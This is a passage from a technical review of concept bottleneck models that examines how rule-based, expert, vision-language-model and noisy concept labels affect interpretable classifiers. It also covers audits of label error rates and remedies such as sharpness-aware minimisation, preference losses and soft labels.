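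Combining rule-based and expert labels worked better. The team first trained the best model on the rule-based labels, then froze its early layers and retrained the rest on expert labels alone. Compared with using only the 842 transactions, this improved the concept score by 9.26% and the share of fraudulent transactions caught by 417.8%, from 15% to about 78%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Most of that improvement probably comes from additional fraud labels rather than from the rules. The company already knew which of the 4.8 million transactions were fraudulent, but the model trained on 842 transactions used only those 842 fraud labels. A fairer baseline would use all the fraud labels and mask the missing concept labels. Belém and colleagues did not test one, so their experiment does not show how much the rule-based labels contributed. The gain in the concept score is about five points,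 and it comes from picking the best of many models on a test set of at most a few hundred transactions.

### Teachers that learn from experts

One can also train a model to imitate the experts instead of deriving labels from rules, as Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) did in *ConceptDistil*, also at Feedzai. Fraud analysts labelled 2,643 transactions for six concepts, such as "suspicious device" and "good customer history". The team used 1,934 of these transactions to train "concept teachers", 203 to tune the teachers and 506 for testing.

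The teachers were random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They could use information available only after a payment arrives, such as the rules it triggered and the later decision of a human reviewer. The teachers assigned concept probabilities to about 460,000 training transactions, and a neural network learned from these probabilities without access to the additional information.

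The student slightly outperformed its teachers, with a mean AUC of 0.781 compared with 0.757. This is possible because a student trained on many examples can average out a teacher's random mistakes, although it will copy the consistent ones. Bento and colleagues attribute the gain solely to the larger amount of data, but the student was also a different kind of model. The test set is also small, with 506 transactions. Two of the concepts occur in only about 11% of these, or some 57 transactions, so the AUC for each has a standard error of about 4 points. The average over six concepts is more precise, but part of the 2.4-point gap could still be due to chance.

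Bento and colleagues write that their approach reduced the labelling effort by more than three orders of magnitude, compared with labelling all of the roughly 500,000 transactions in their sample. Their own counts give a smaller saving:

500,000 / 2,643 ≈ 189

That is a little over two orders of magnitude. Leaving out the tuning and test labels raises the ratio only to 259. The claim would hold for the full dataset of 5.5 million transactions, which the teachers also labelled, but the accuracy of those labels is unknown. The analysts labelled only a sample of the cases about which the existing fraud system was most uncertain. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset with the same size and split, where 21.6% of such uncertain cases were fraudulent, compared with 2% of all transactions. The teachers may be more or less accurate on ordinary payments than on the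 uncertain cases.

### Two ways to use a vision-language model

For images, the usual substitute for an expert is a vision-language model. CBMs built this way differ mainly in whether the vision-language model supplies a similarity score or a yes/no answer.

Label-free CBM and LaBo (short for "language in a bottle") use similarity scores:

1. A language model proposes concepts that should help to tell the classes apart, or an expert supplies the list.
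2. CLIP scores each training image x against each phrase tⱼ by the cosine similarity of their vectors, cⱼ = cos(E_X(x), E_T(tⱼ)).
3. Label-free CBM trains a concept predictor to reproduce these scores. LaBo skips this step and uses the scores directly, so it has to run CLIP on every new image.
4. A linear label predictor learns the task from the scores.

Similarity scores have no natural boundary between "present" and "absent". Suppose the phrase "white belly" has a similarity of 0.27 to a magpie and 0.25 to a crow. The magpie correctly ranks higher, but you can't tell from the crow's score that its belly is black.

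VLG-CBM (for "vision-language-guided") uses yes/no labels instead. It passes the concept phrases to Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts free text and returns boxes with confidence values. A concept is labeled present if the detector returns a box for it with confidence above a chosen threshold. The concept predictor trains on these labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. VLG-CBM can also crop the images to these boxes and use the crops as extra training images, so that the predictor relies less on the background.

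Like the ImageNet model of Shi and colleagues, VLG-CBM searches each image only for the concepts of that image's class, so the concept labels reveal the class to the model. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* demonstrates the problem by replacing every bird concept with a random phrase such as "bird pizza". The resulting model was almost as accurate on CUB as an ordinary network, using only one or two concepts per prediction. If the detector looks for "bird pizza" only in pictures of magpies, every positive label for "bird pizza" effectively labels the image as a magpie.

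When the detector instead searched every image for every concept, accuracy fell considerably for both real and random concepts. Searching ImageNet this way would also have taken about 300 days on a single graphics processor.

### Do the labels agree with the experts?

In 2025, Debole and colleagues compared all three methods with an ordinary CBM trained on expert labels. They added a simple baseline, "Naïve", which uses the small multimodal model LLaVA-Phi3 to label whether each concept is in the image and trains a CBM on those labels.

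All the models used the experts' concept lists. This avoided the odd entries found in lists proposed by language models, which for birds included "loud, rasping voice", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". It also let the team compare the machine's labels with the experts' labels for each concept.

The three datasets were Shapes3D (42 concepts, used to detect a red pill-shaped object), CelebA (39 concepts, used to predict the recorded gender) and CUB (112 concepts and 200 species). The table gives precision, then recall, for the labels from each source.

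| Label source | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels are worst on Shapes3D, even though its images are the simplest. Each image has exactly 5 of the 42 concepts (a floor colour, a wall colour, and the object's colour, size and shape). About 12% of the expert labels are therefore positive, so LLaVA's precision of 0.13 is roughly what random guessing would achieve. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-drawn scenes differ too much from the photographs these models were trained on.

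The bird results look too good. In Saralajew and colleagues' figures, the human workers' recall against the class-level labels is only about two thirds, and their precision is a little over one half. A detector can hardly find a hidden wing more reliably than a person can. The most likely explanation is that Grounding DINO received only the concepts on each species' list, as in VLG-CBM's original procedure.

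Each question gave LLaVA a hint by first stating the class of the image. A model told that an image shows a magpie can answer "white belly" from general knowledge about magpies, without using the image. On CelebA, the hint was the person's gender, which is also what the finished CBM has to predict.

To get yes/no answers from CLIP, Debole and colleagues trained a logistic regression on CLIP's embeddings for each concept. Label-free CBM and LaBo instead compare an image with a phrase, so the CLIP row does not measure the labels they use. The table therefore supports the claim that label quality varies greatly between datasets better than it supports any ranking of the sources.

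### Good predictions from poor concepts

Debole and colleagues then trained the CBMs and measured task F1, the quality of the concept scores, leakage and disentanglement. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Dataset | Model | Task F1 | Concept score | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | CBM, expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | Naïve | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
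| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | CBM, expert labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | Naïve | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | CBM, expert labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
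| | Naïve | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The paper calls the concept score the area under the ROC curve, but this is probably a mistake, because a value of 0.17 would mean that the model ranks most images backwards. The numbers make more sense as areas under the precision-recall curve, where random scores get roughly the share of positive labels, which is 0.12 on Shapes3D, 0.20 on CUB and 0.22 on CelebA. The AUCs that Debole and colleagues published in 2026 support this reading, since the best models with only VLM labels scored well above 0.5 on all three datasets.

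A model can make good task predictions from poor concepts. Label-free CBM detected the red pill almost as well as the CBM with expert labels (0.96 compared with 0.99), although its concept score was less than a third as high. On CUB, it named species nearly as well as the CBM, even though its concept scores were only slightly better than chance.

The leakage column helps to explain how. Debole and colleagues sorted the concepts from least to most correlated with the task label. They then trained one classifier on the true labels of the first ℓ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, for every ℓ from 1 to the total number k:

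gap(ℓ) = F1 from predicted scores − F1 from true labels

leakage = average of max(gap, 0) / (1 − average F1 from true labels)

Suppose the true labels for three concepts give F1 scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, while the model's scores for those concepts give 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The gaps are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.17. The true labels' average F1 is 0.67, so dividing the average gap by 1 − 0.67 gives a leakage of 0.5. In Shapes3D, the floor's colour is irrelevant to whether the object is a red pill. If the "red floor" score still helps to detect red pills, it must contain information about something other than the floor.

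Naïve's leakage of 0.99 on CelebA is consistent with LLaVA having been told each person's gender. VLG-CBM has almost no leakage on Shapes3D, but only because its scores contain little information. The low values on CUB are not reassuring either, because true class-level labels identify the species perfectly once there are enough of them, so the model's scores have little chance to do better. Sorting by correlation also makes little sense for 200 species, which have no natural order.

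The disentanglement of score i is

Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ) / log k

Here Pᵢ describes how score i's usefulness is divided among the k true concepts, and H is entropy. A score equally informative about 15 of the 42 concepts in Shapes3D would have a value of 0.28, the same as the average for Label-free CBM. On CelebA, the CLIP-based models mixed up "goatee", "no beard" and "smiling" the most.

The expert-supervised CBM and the other models often used different backbones as well as different labels. On CUB, all except LaBo started from a network already trained to identify the 200 species. The lack of this pretraining probably explains LaBo's low species F1, and its presence explains how Label-free CBM could identify species without good concepts.

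Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show mathematically why a pretrained backbone makes this possible. Suppose a backbone describes each image by two numbers, a and b, and someone invents two meaningless concepts:

- pizza = 0.3a − 0.8b
- violin = 0.5a + 0.2b

The label predictor can recover a exactly as (0.2 × pizza + 0.8 × violin) / 0.46, and b similarly. It can then classify the image as the backbone would. In general, if the backbone's features vary in only m independent directions, m random scores are enough to recover them. Task accuracy therefore provides almost no evidence about the quality of machine-made concept labels, and one has to check the labels themselves.

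### Newer models as annotators

CLIP dates from 2021 and LLaVA-Phi3 is a small model, so current models may not make the same errors. There is little evidence on newer models. In the CUB test from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, GPT-4.1 reached at most 74% agreement with the crowd workers, when given 25 example photographs of each attribute. When it labelled grids of images, agreement was 69.5% with the examples and 65.9% with only the attribute's name.

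Whether 74% is good depends on what share of the images had the attribute. In a random sample of photographs, always answering "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. The experiment excluded attributes with fewer than 50 positive examples, which suggests the samples contained a larger share of positives. If half were positive, guessing would score 50%. The workers' errors also limit how high any annotator could score, so the improvement from adding examples is more informative than the scores themselves.

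*VIGOR* (2026) tests whether multimodal models can locate the things they mention by comparing their evidence with outlines drawn around each concept. Current models often failed, especially on relations between objects and apparent motion. A model may correctly say that a belly is white without being able to outline it, but such failures suggest that some correct answers come from context rather than from the relevant part of the image.

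*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) used five small open models to judge explanations from CBMs. People first chose the better of two explanations for the same image. The sum of the five models' ratings matched 70.7% of the clear human preferences, compared with 63.3% for the best single model and 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 83% where all three human judges agreed, which happened in only 31% of cases. Judging explanations differs from labelling concepts, but pooling several models may also help with labels if they do not all make the same mistakes.

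The wording of the question affects the labels too. *ConceptTree* (2026), a method for robots that handle objects, has GPT-5.1 answer 1 or 0 for every concept in an image and tells it to answer 0 when uncertain. This avoids invented objects, but a half-hidden object then gets the same label as an absent one. Allowing a third answer, "cannot tell", would make it possible to leave those image-concept pairs out of the training loss.

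None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026, so a project that uses one of those models cannot take the model's error rate from the literature.

### Labels for a trillion words

Language models need more concept labels than people could supply. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduces Steerling-8B, a language model that passes its predictions through a layer of named concepts, together with unnamed concepts and a remainder. Its training text has about 11 billion passages and its concept list has 33,732 entries, so labeling every passage for every concept would take about 370 trillion labels.

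The team created the concepts and the labels in three stages:

1. An open language model from Mistral read 44 million passages and wrote about 10 to 15 free-form tags for each, such as "fishing techniques". This produced 14 million different tags.
2. An algorithm grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. A language model scored how coherent the clusters were, which removed about 17,000 of them, and then named the rest. Merging near-duplicates left roughly 33,600 concepts, to which the team added about 130 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and AI alignment.
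3. A small annotator model learned to predict these labels from 2.3 million passages and then labelled the whole collection.

To check the labels, another language model rated each one's relevance to its passage from 1 to 5. A label passed if it scored 2 or more, so the concept only had to be minimally present. The pass rate was 97.5% for the original tags and 98.0% for the merged concepts.

The annotator's predictions, which Steerling-8B learned from as labels, were rated lower, with an average of 2.94 compared with 3.50 for the merged concepts. The reported success rate of 95.5% is based on each passage's average rating, which can hide individual errors. For example, a passage with labels rated 1, 1 and 5 passes with an average of 2.3, although two of its three labels are wrong.

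People rated labels from the first two stages on samples of 50 passages. Their ratings were about 0.4 points higher than the language model's, so the automatic ratings may be slightly too strict. For the annotator, Madsen and colleagues report only automatic ratings. All these checks cover only labels that a model assigned, about eight per passage for the annotator, so they cannot measure how many concepts the model missed. Steerling-8B's concept loss still treats every unassigned concept as absent, an assumption that also causes problems with positive-only image labels.

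A label applies to a whole passage, while the model makes a prediction at every token (a word or part of one). The loss therefore combines the predictions p at the individual tokens into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

P(passage) = 1 − Π (1 − p)

Predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. One high prediction is enough to match a positive label, so the model can learn where in the passage the concept occurs without anyone marking the place.

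Madsen and colleagues also ran a larger human study, which tested the concept names rather than the labels. For each concept, people saw the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and mostly noise in 17%. In a blind comparison for 34 concepts, they rated the machine's names 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people 3.50. So the names usually describe the labelled passages well as a group. A name can fit the group even if many individual passages are mislabelled, because the unusually common words come from the correctly labelled ones.

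### What a small audit can establish

An expert can estimate the error rate of machine-made labels by checking a random sample. If a share p of n checked labels is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If an expert checks 400 labels and finds 40 errors, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a margin of 3 percentage points. That margin is about the same whether the full table has a million labels or a trillion. If the expert finds no errors in 300 labels, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

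The overall error rate can be misleading when most concepts are absent, so it is better to sample the machine's "present" and "absent" labels separately. For example, a model might mark 264,000 of the 1.32 million cells in a table the size of CUB's as present. If an expert checks 200 labels of each kind and finds 30 false positives and 10 missed concepts, the precision is 85%, with a margin of error of 5 points.

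The recall takes one more step. Ten misses in 200 is only 5%, but 5% of the 1,056,000 "absent" cells is 52,800 missed concepts. The model found about 224,400 concepts correctly, so its recall is

224,400 / (224,400 + 52,800) = 81%

This estimate is less certain than the precision. With 10 misses in 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.7% to 9%, which puts the recall between about 70% and 89%. To narrow this range, the expert should devote most additional checks to the "absent" labels.

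Four hundred judgements are enough to assess the table as a whole, but not each concept in it. Repeating the audit for all 112 concepts would take 44,800 judgements, about twice as many as describing every species by hand would require. Checking 20 "present" labels per concept would take only 2,240. Even if all 20 are correct, the error rate for that concept could be as high as 14%. But if 12 are wrong, the concept needs a better description or human labels.

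The expert should also record where the errors occur. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that random mistakes can cancel out in training, while consistent ones, such as always labelling "sky" and "clouds" together, distort the concept. If 25 of the 40 errors in the first example concern tails, or a single family of birds, there is a serious problem that can't be seen from the 10% average.

Audit labels can also help decide which machine labels to keep. If 97% of the answers with a stated confidence above 0.9 are correct in the audit, but only 70% of the others are, a project can use the first group and mask the second. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose a more formal version of this, which gives statistical guarantees for labels from language models and accounts for their uncertainty in training.

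An audit needs reliable reference labels. Experts should label without seeing the machine's answers, since people tend to accept plausible suggestions. A second expert should label some of the same cells to show how often experts agree with each other. If the machine agrees with an expert on 85% of cells, that is close to the agreement between experts if they agree on 86%, but well below it if they agree on 96%. If a team uses the audit results to improve its prompt or choose between models, it needs a fresh sample to measure the final error rate.

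## How much damage do wrong labels do?

An audit can show what share of the concept labels are wrong, but not how those errors affect a model trained on them. To measure the effect, researchers corrupt a known share of the labels in a dataset and train on the result. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) did this for CUB and AwA2 in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They flipped each concept label between "present" and "absent" with a fixed probability. They trained the two parts of the CBM independently, so the label predictor also learned from the flipped labels.

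| Labels flipped | CUB, concept accuracy (%) | CUB, species accuracy (%) | CUB, species accuracy with every concept corrected (%) | AwA2, concept accuracy (%) | AwA2, task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 74.3 | 99.8 | 78.5 | 86.5 |
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 | 78.4 | 85.5 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 95.7 | 78.1 | 82.3 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 53.1 | 75.3 | 41.9 |

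With 40% of the concept labels flipped, the bird model was close to useless, although its concept accuracy had fallen by only 11 points. Flipping the species labels instead did far less harm, and flipping both was hardly worse than flipping the concept labels alone. The AwA2 model was less affected, but its concept accuracy is hard to interpret because it was only 78.5% even with clean labels, compared with 95.9% for the fully supervised CEM of Hu and colleagues.

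### Why the species suffer more than the concepts

On CUB, a model that always answers "absent" gets about 80% of the concepts right. The clean model's accuracy is 16.5 points above that baseline, while the model trained with 40% label flips is only 5.4 points above it, so the flips remove two thirds of the improvement. The model with flipped labels gets about 16 of the 112 concepts wrong per bird, compared with 4 for the clean model.

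These errors are also concentrated in a few concepts. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts are. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the others. Some of this gap follows from the definition, which selects the concepts that did worst, but the same concepts tended to be susceptible when the team repeated the experiment with new random flips.

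Park and colleagues suspect that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, but a simpler explanation is that they are mostly the concepts the bird has. A typical bird has about 20% of the concepts, which is close to 23%. A model that nearly always answers "absent" would be almost perfect on the absent concepts and wrong more than half the time on the present ones.

Flipping labels can push a model towards this behaviour. With 40% flips, a present concept has the label "present" in 60% of cases and an absent one in 40%. Over the whole dataset, the share of "present" labels is

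0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44

A model that cannot yet tell the birds apart predicts about 0.44 for everything. If training moves its prediction for a present concept only a third of the way from 0.44 to 0.6, it reaches 0.49 and the answer is still "absent". For an absent concept, any prediction between 0.40 and 0.44 gives the right answer. (The experiments gave rare labels extra weight in the loss, which should reduce this bias.)

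Failing to detect concepts that are present especially harms species classification, because a linear label predictor identifies a species largely from the concepts it has. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights were all susceptible.

Wrong concept labels also harm the label predictor. When every concept is corrected by hand, any remaining errors come from the label predictor alone. With 30% of the training labels flipped, it still identifies 89.4% of the birds from correct concepts, so most of the damage is in the scores it normally receives from the concept predictor. With 40% flipped, it identifies only 53.1%, less than the model trained on clean labels achieves without any corrections. At that rate, the training lists mark about 49 concepts as present per bird, while a real bird has about 22.

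Training the label predictor on the concept predictor's actual outputs raised species accuracy from 23.3% to 47.0% when 30% of labels were flipped, with the same concept scores, but species accuracy was only 6.1% when 40% were flipped. Joint training kept species accuracy at 50.1% even with 40% flipped, but its concept accuracy fell to 57.3%, far below what always answering "absent" would score. Its remaining species accuracy must have come largely from leakage.

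### Would a vote undo the flips?

Park and colleagues used Koh and colleagues' class-level bird labels, so all photographs of a species had the same labels before the flips. They say that the flips were independent, but not whether they drew them once per photograph or once per species.

The labels were probably flipped separately for each photograph. If 20% of a species' labels had been wrong in the same way in every photograph, a model that learned them would have agreed with the correct labels only about 80% of the time, but the model scored 91.6%. It could not have scored that high if the test labels had been flipped as well.

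Flips of this kind are as easy to undo as the independent errors of crowd workers. Among the 30 or so training photographs of a species, the number K of wrong labels for one concept follows a binomial distribution, and a majority vote fails if K is at least 15 (counting ties as failures). With 20% flips, that almost never happens:

P(K ≥ 15) = Σₖ₌₁₅³⁰ C(30, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8³⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0002

| Labels flipped | Votes that fail | Wrong cells in the species table (of 22,400) |
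|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02% | about 5 |
| 30% | 1.7% | about 380 |
| 40% | 17.5% | about 3,900 |

At 20%, voting would restore nearly the whole table, and species accuracy should return from 50.3% to about 74%. At 40%, voting would more than halve the errors but copy the remaining ones to every photograph of the species. AwA2 has hundreds of images per class, so voting would work there even at 40%. The published losses therefore apply to someone who has class-level labels, knows that the copies of those labels contain random errors, and doesn't combine them by voting.

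The experiment is more relevant to labels that vary from image to image, where voting across a class isn't possible. But human errors differ from random flips. Flipping 40% of labels makes 73% of the "present" labels on CUB false. Workers who choose a belly colour from a list may pick the wrong one, but they rarely select half the colours. Park and colleagues also tried corrupting labels within groups such as wing colour, and corrupting neighbouring concepts together. Both did about as much damage as independent flips, though concept accuracy fell slightly more at the 40% rate. These errors were still largely random, so they don't represent a mistake that most annotators share.

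When annotators all make the same mistake, task accuracy can stay nearly intact even though the concepts are wrong, whereas random errors lower it. If every annotator calls a rufous belly red, the model learns to do the same, and the wrong colour helps to identify the species as well as the right one would. Park and colleagues also had ChatGPT describe each bird species using the CUB attributes. By their measure, its labels agreed with the dataset 21.8% of the time, yet species accuracy fell by only 5.8 points.

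The results for other kinds of CBM are harder to interpret. With 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, the CEM's concept accuracy was 79.2%, 69.8% and 60.0%, almost exactly the share of labels left unflipped. This could happen if the model memorised its training labels, including the flipped ones, or if the test labels were flipped too. It is therefore unclear whether the CEM is really more sensitive to label errors than the CBM.

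### Flatter minima and better-chosen corrections

Park and colleagues propose one remedy for training and another for test time. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for model weights w that keep the loss low even after a small change ε:

min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

Finding the worst change exactly would be too slow, so SAM takes a step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

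ε = ρ · ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

It then computes the gradient at w + ε and uses it to update w. This requires two gradient calculations per step instead of one.

Suppose a model with a single weight can settle in one of two valleys. The loss is 50w² in the first and 0.1 + 0.5v² in the second, where w and v are the distances from each valley's lowest point. Ordinary training favors the first valley because its minimum loss is 0, compared with 0.1 in the second. SAM favors the second because the highest loss within ρ = 0.1 of the lowest point is 0.105 there, compared with 0.5 in the first. Fitting individual wrong labels often requires finely tuned weights, which tend to lie in narrow valleys like the first.

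The remedy at test time is to correct the concepts with the highest entropy first. Active learning also uses entropy to choose training labels. The table shows species accuracy (%) on CUB before and after ten corrections.

| Training and order of corrections | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random order | 74.3 → 76.8 | 50.3 → 62.1 | 4.0 → 6.3 |
| Ordinary, most uncertain first | 74.3 → 87.0 | 50.3 → 82.0 | 4.0 → 10.7 |
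| SAM, random order | 79.0 → 81.1 | 54.2 → 65.6 | 5.0 → 7.1 |
| SAM, most uncertain first | 79.0 → 90.9 | 54.2 → 85.1 | 5.0 → 12.4 |

On CUB, SAM raised species accuracy by 4.7 points with clean labels, 3.9 with 20% of labels flipped, 5.2 with 30% and 1.0 with 40%. Because the gains did not grow steadily with the share of wrong labels, SAM looks like a generally better way to train on CUB rather than a specific remedy for wrong labels. On AwA2, it gained 1.3 points with clean labels and between 1.5 and 4.7 with flipped ones.

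Choosing corrections by entropy made a much larger difference when 20% of labels were flipped, but neither remedy was enough at 40%. As in other intervention tests on CUB, the corrections come from the species list, which inflates the gains. A real user may also make mistakes, and wrong corrections reduced accuracy more in models trained on flipped labels than in the model trained on clean ones.

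Park and colleagues show mathematically that the concepts with the highest entropy are the most worth correcting, assuming that all concepts have about equal weight in the label predictor and that the chance of an error rises with entropy. The second assumption fails for predictions that are confident but wrong.

### A loss that doesn't assume correct labels

Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, changed the concept loss itself. They adapted a method for training language models on pairs of answers, in which people say which answer they prefer. For concepts, the model draws its own guess c′ at random from its predicted probabilities, and the loss treats the recorded label c as preferable to that guess:

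L = −ln σ( ln [π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − ln [π(c′|x) / π₀(c′|x)] )

Here π is the model's probability and π₀ a prior. If the prior treats both answers as equally likely, it cancels out. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. There are then two cases for a yes/no concept:

- If the guess matches the label, the loss is −ln 0.5, whatever p is, and the model learns nothing.
- If the guess differs, the loss is −ln p, the ordinary cross-entropy.

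The second case occurs with probability 1 − p, so the average slope of the loss is (1 − p)² instead of the usual 1 − p. This slope determines how strongly a label affects the model during training.

Penaloza and colleagues prove that wrong labels shift this gradient less than they shift the ordinary one, but only because the new gradient is smaller for every label. Halving the ordinary loss would also reduce the shift. It matters more how strongly wrong labels affect the gradient compared with correct ones.

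Suppose a model correctly gives a white belly a probability of 0.8. The new loss reduces a wrong "absent" label's pull on the prediction by 20%, from 0.80 to 0.64, but reduces a correct "present" label's pull by 80%, from 0.20 to 0.04. If 20% of labels are flipped, the ordinary loss would settle at a probability of 0.8 for a plainly white belly, and the new loss at 0.67. The new loss keeps predictions further from 0 and 1, which may protect against overfitting, but the formula doesn't explain why it should resist wrong labels.

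The experiments are more favourable. In one, the team swapped labels within groups of related concepts, for example by recording red wings as brown. The table shows species accuracy in per cent, then concept AUC, for jointly trained CBMs on CUB.

| Groups altered | Ordinary loss | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 / 0.937 | 80.0 / 0.952 |
| 10% | 74.1 / 0.914 | 79.6 / 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9 / 0.851 | 79.3 / 0.893 |
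| 30% | 68.1 / 0.757 | 78.4 / 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2 / 0.652 | 78.0 / 0.695 |

When 40% of the groups are altered, species accuracy falls by only 2 points with the preference loss, compared with 7 with the ordinary loss. But concept AUC falls by 0.26 and 0.29 respectively, so the preference loss protects the species predictions far better than it protects the concepts. A model that classifies 78% of the birds correctly with a concept AUC of 0.695 must rely heavily on leakage.

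In a second experiment, Penaloza and colleagues used the certainty ratings that CUB's workers gave with their answers, flipping 10% of the labels with the highest rating and 40% of those with the lowest. This is closer to real errors, since people make more mistakes when they are unsure. The preference loss again did better, with 79.3% species accuracy and an AUC of 0.913, compared with 73.3% and 0.876. This loss adds only about 5% to the training time.

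### Is a wrong label worse than none?

An annotator who is unsure of a label can guess or leave it blank. *Federated Concept-Based Models* (Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) directly compares wrong labels with missing ones in federated learning, where several institutions train a shared model without exchanging their data. In the paper's setting, each institution also has labels for only some of the concepts. One experiment removed a share of the available concept labels, and another replaced the same share with wrong ones.

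They tested a CEM and C²BM, a CBM in which concepts can depend on one another. The two benchmarks, ASIA and ALARM, were simulated from small probability models of medical problems. The table shows concept accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Data and model | All labels kept | 30% missing | 30% wrong | 90% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIA, CEM | 91.0 | 90.9 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| ASIA, C²BM | 91.2 | 91.0 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
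| ALARM, CEM | 90.2 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 86.8 |
| ALARM, C²BM | 89.9 | 89.7 | 87.9 | 85.1 |

Removing 30% of the labels lowered scores by at most 0.2 points, while corrupting 30% lowered them by between 1.1 and 2.4 points. On ASIA, corrupting 30% did about as much harm as removing 90%, but on ALARM, removing 90% did more harm.

Fenoglio and colleagues also tested 60% and 90% wrong labels, and concept accuracy fell sharply, in one case to 7%. These results can't be compared fairly with those for missing labels, because once more than half of the yes/no labels are wrong, a model that learns them well will score badly. The effect on task accuracy is less clear. For the CEM on ALARM, task accuracy fell from 69.9% to 62.3% with 30% of the labels missing but rose to 73.1% with 30% wrong, although the result with missing labels varied greatly between runs.

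Information theory gives a rough exchange rate between the two problems. A yes/no label that is wrong with probability γ carries

1 + γ · log₂ γ + (1 − γ) · log₂(1 − γ)

bits of information, if both answers are equally common. A correct label carries 1 bit and a blank carries none.

| Error rate | Information per label (bits) | Equivalent share of missing labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 47% |
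| 20% | 0.28 | 72% |
| 30% | 0.12 | 88% |
| 40% | 0.03 | 97% |

By this measure, a table with 30% errors carries about as much information as one that is 88% empty, which fits the results on ASIA. The formula gives an upper limit on what any method could learn, but doesn't predict what a particular model will learn. It still suggests that masking labels the annotator guessed loses little information. If an annotator is right 60% of the time on hidden tails, 100 such labels carry as much information as three correct ones.

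### Letting annotators say how sure they are

Instead of choosing between a guess and a blank, an annotator can give a probability. *Soft* labels of this kind fit into the usual loss without any change to the model. If the annotator gives a probability q that the concept is present, the cross-entropy is

L = −q · ln p − (1 − q) · ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when the model's prediction p equals q. Suppose an annotator is 70% sure that the magpie in deep shade has a white belly. A hard label of 1 would push the model towards certainty, while the soft label pushes it towards 0.7. Over many equally dark photographs, hard labels would also average out to 0.7 if the annotator were right 70% of the time. A soft label provides that average at once, but only if the annotator's confidence is accurate. Someone who says 95% and is right 70% of the time is adding errors to the data.

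*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) describes a platform for collecting soft labels and uses it to relabel part of CUB. Participants spread their confidence over all the options in a group, such as the possible colours of a wing. The resulting dataset, CUB-S, contains nearly 5,000 such answers. At 28 groups per photograph, that is enough for fewer than 180 photographs, so CUB-S is better suited to testing models than to training them from scratch.

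The study also examined uncertain interventions. In the toy example, correcting the white belly to 1 gives the magpie a probability of 0.94. A user who is only 70% sure could enter 0.7 instead, which gives 0.83. A real label predictor may give less sensible results if it was trained only on zeros and ones. According to the study, existing concept-based models handled the detailed uncertainty in CUB-S poorly. Training on uncertain labels made models better at handling uncertain answers at test time.

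### One vote or three?

A team can also reduce errors by asking several people the same question. If each is wrong 20% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is wrong with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

With a fixed budget, the team can collect one vote on every cell, with 20% of the labels wrong, or three votes on a third of the cells, with 10.4% wrong.

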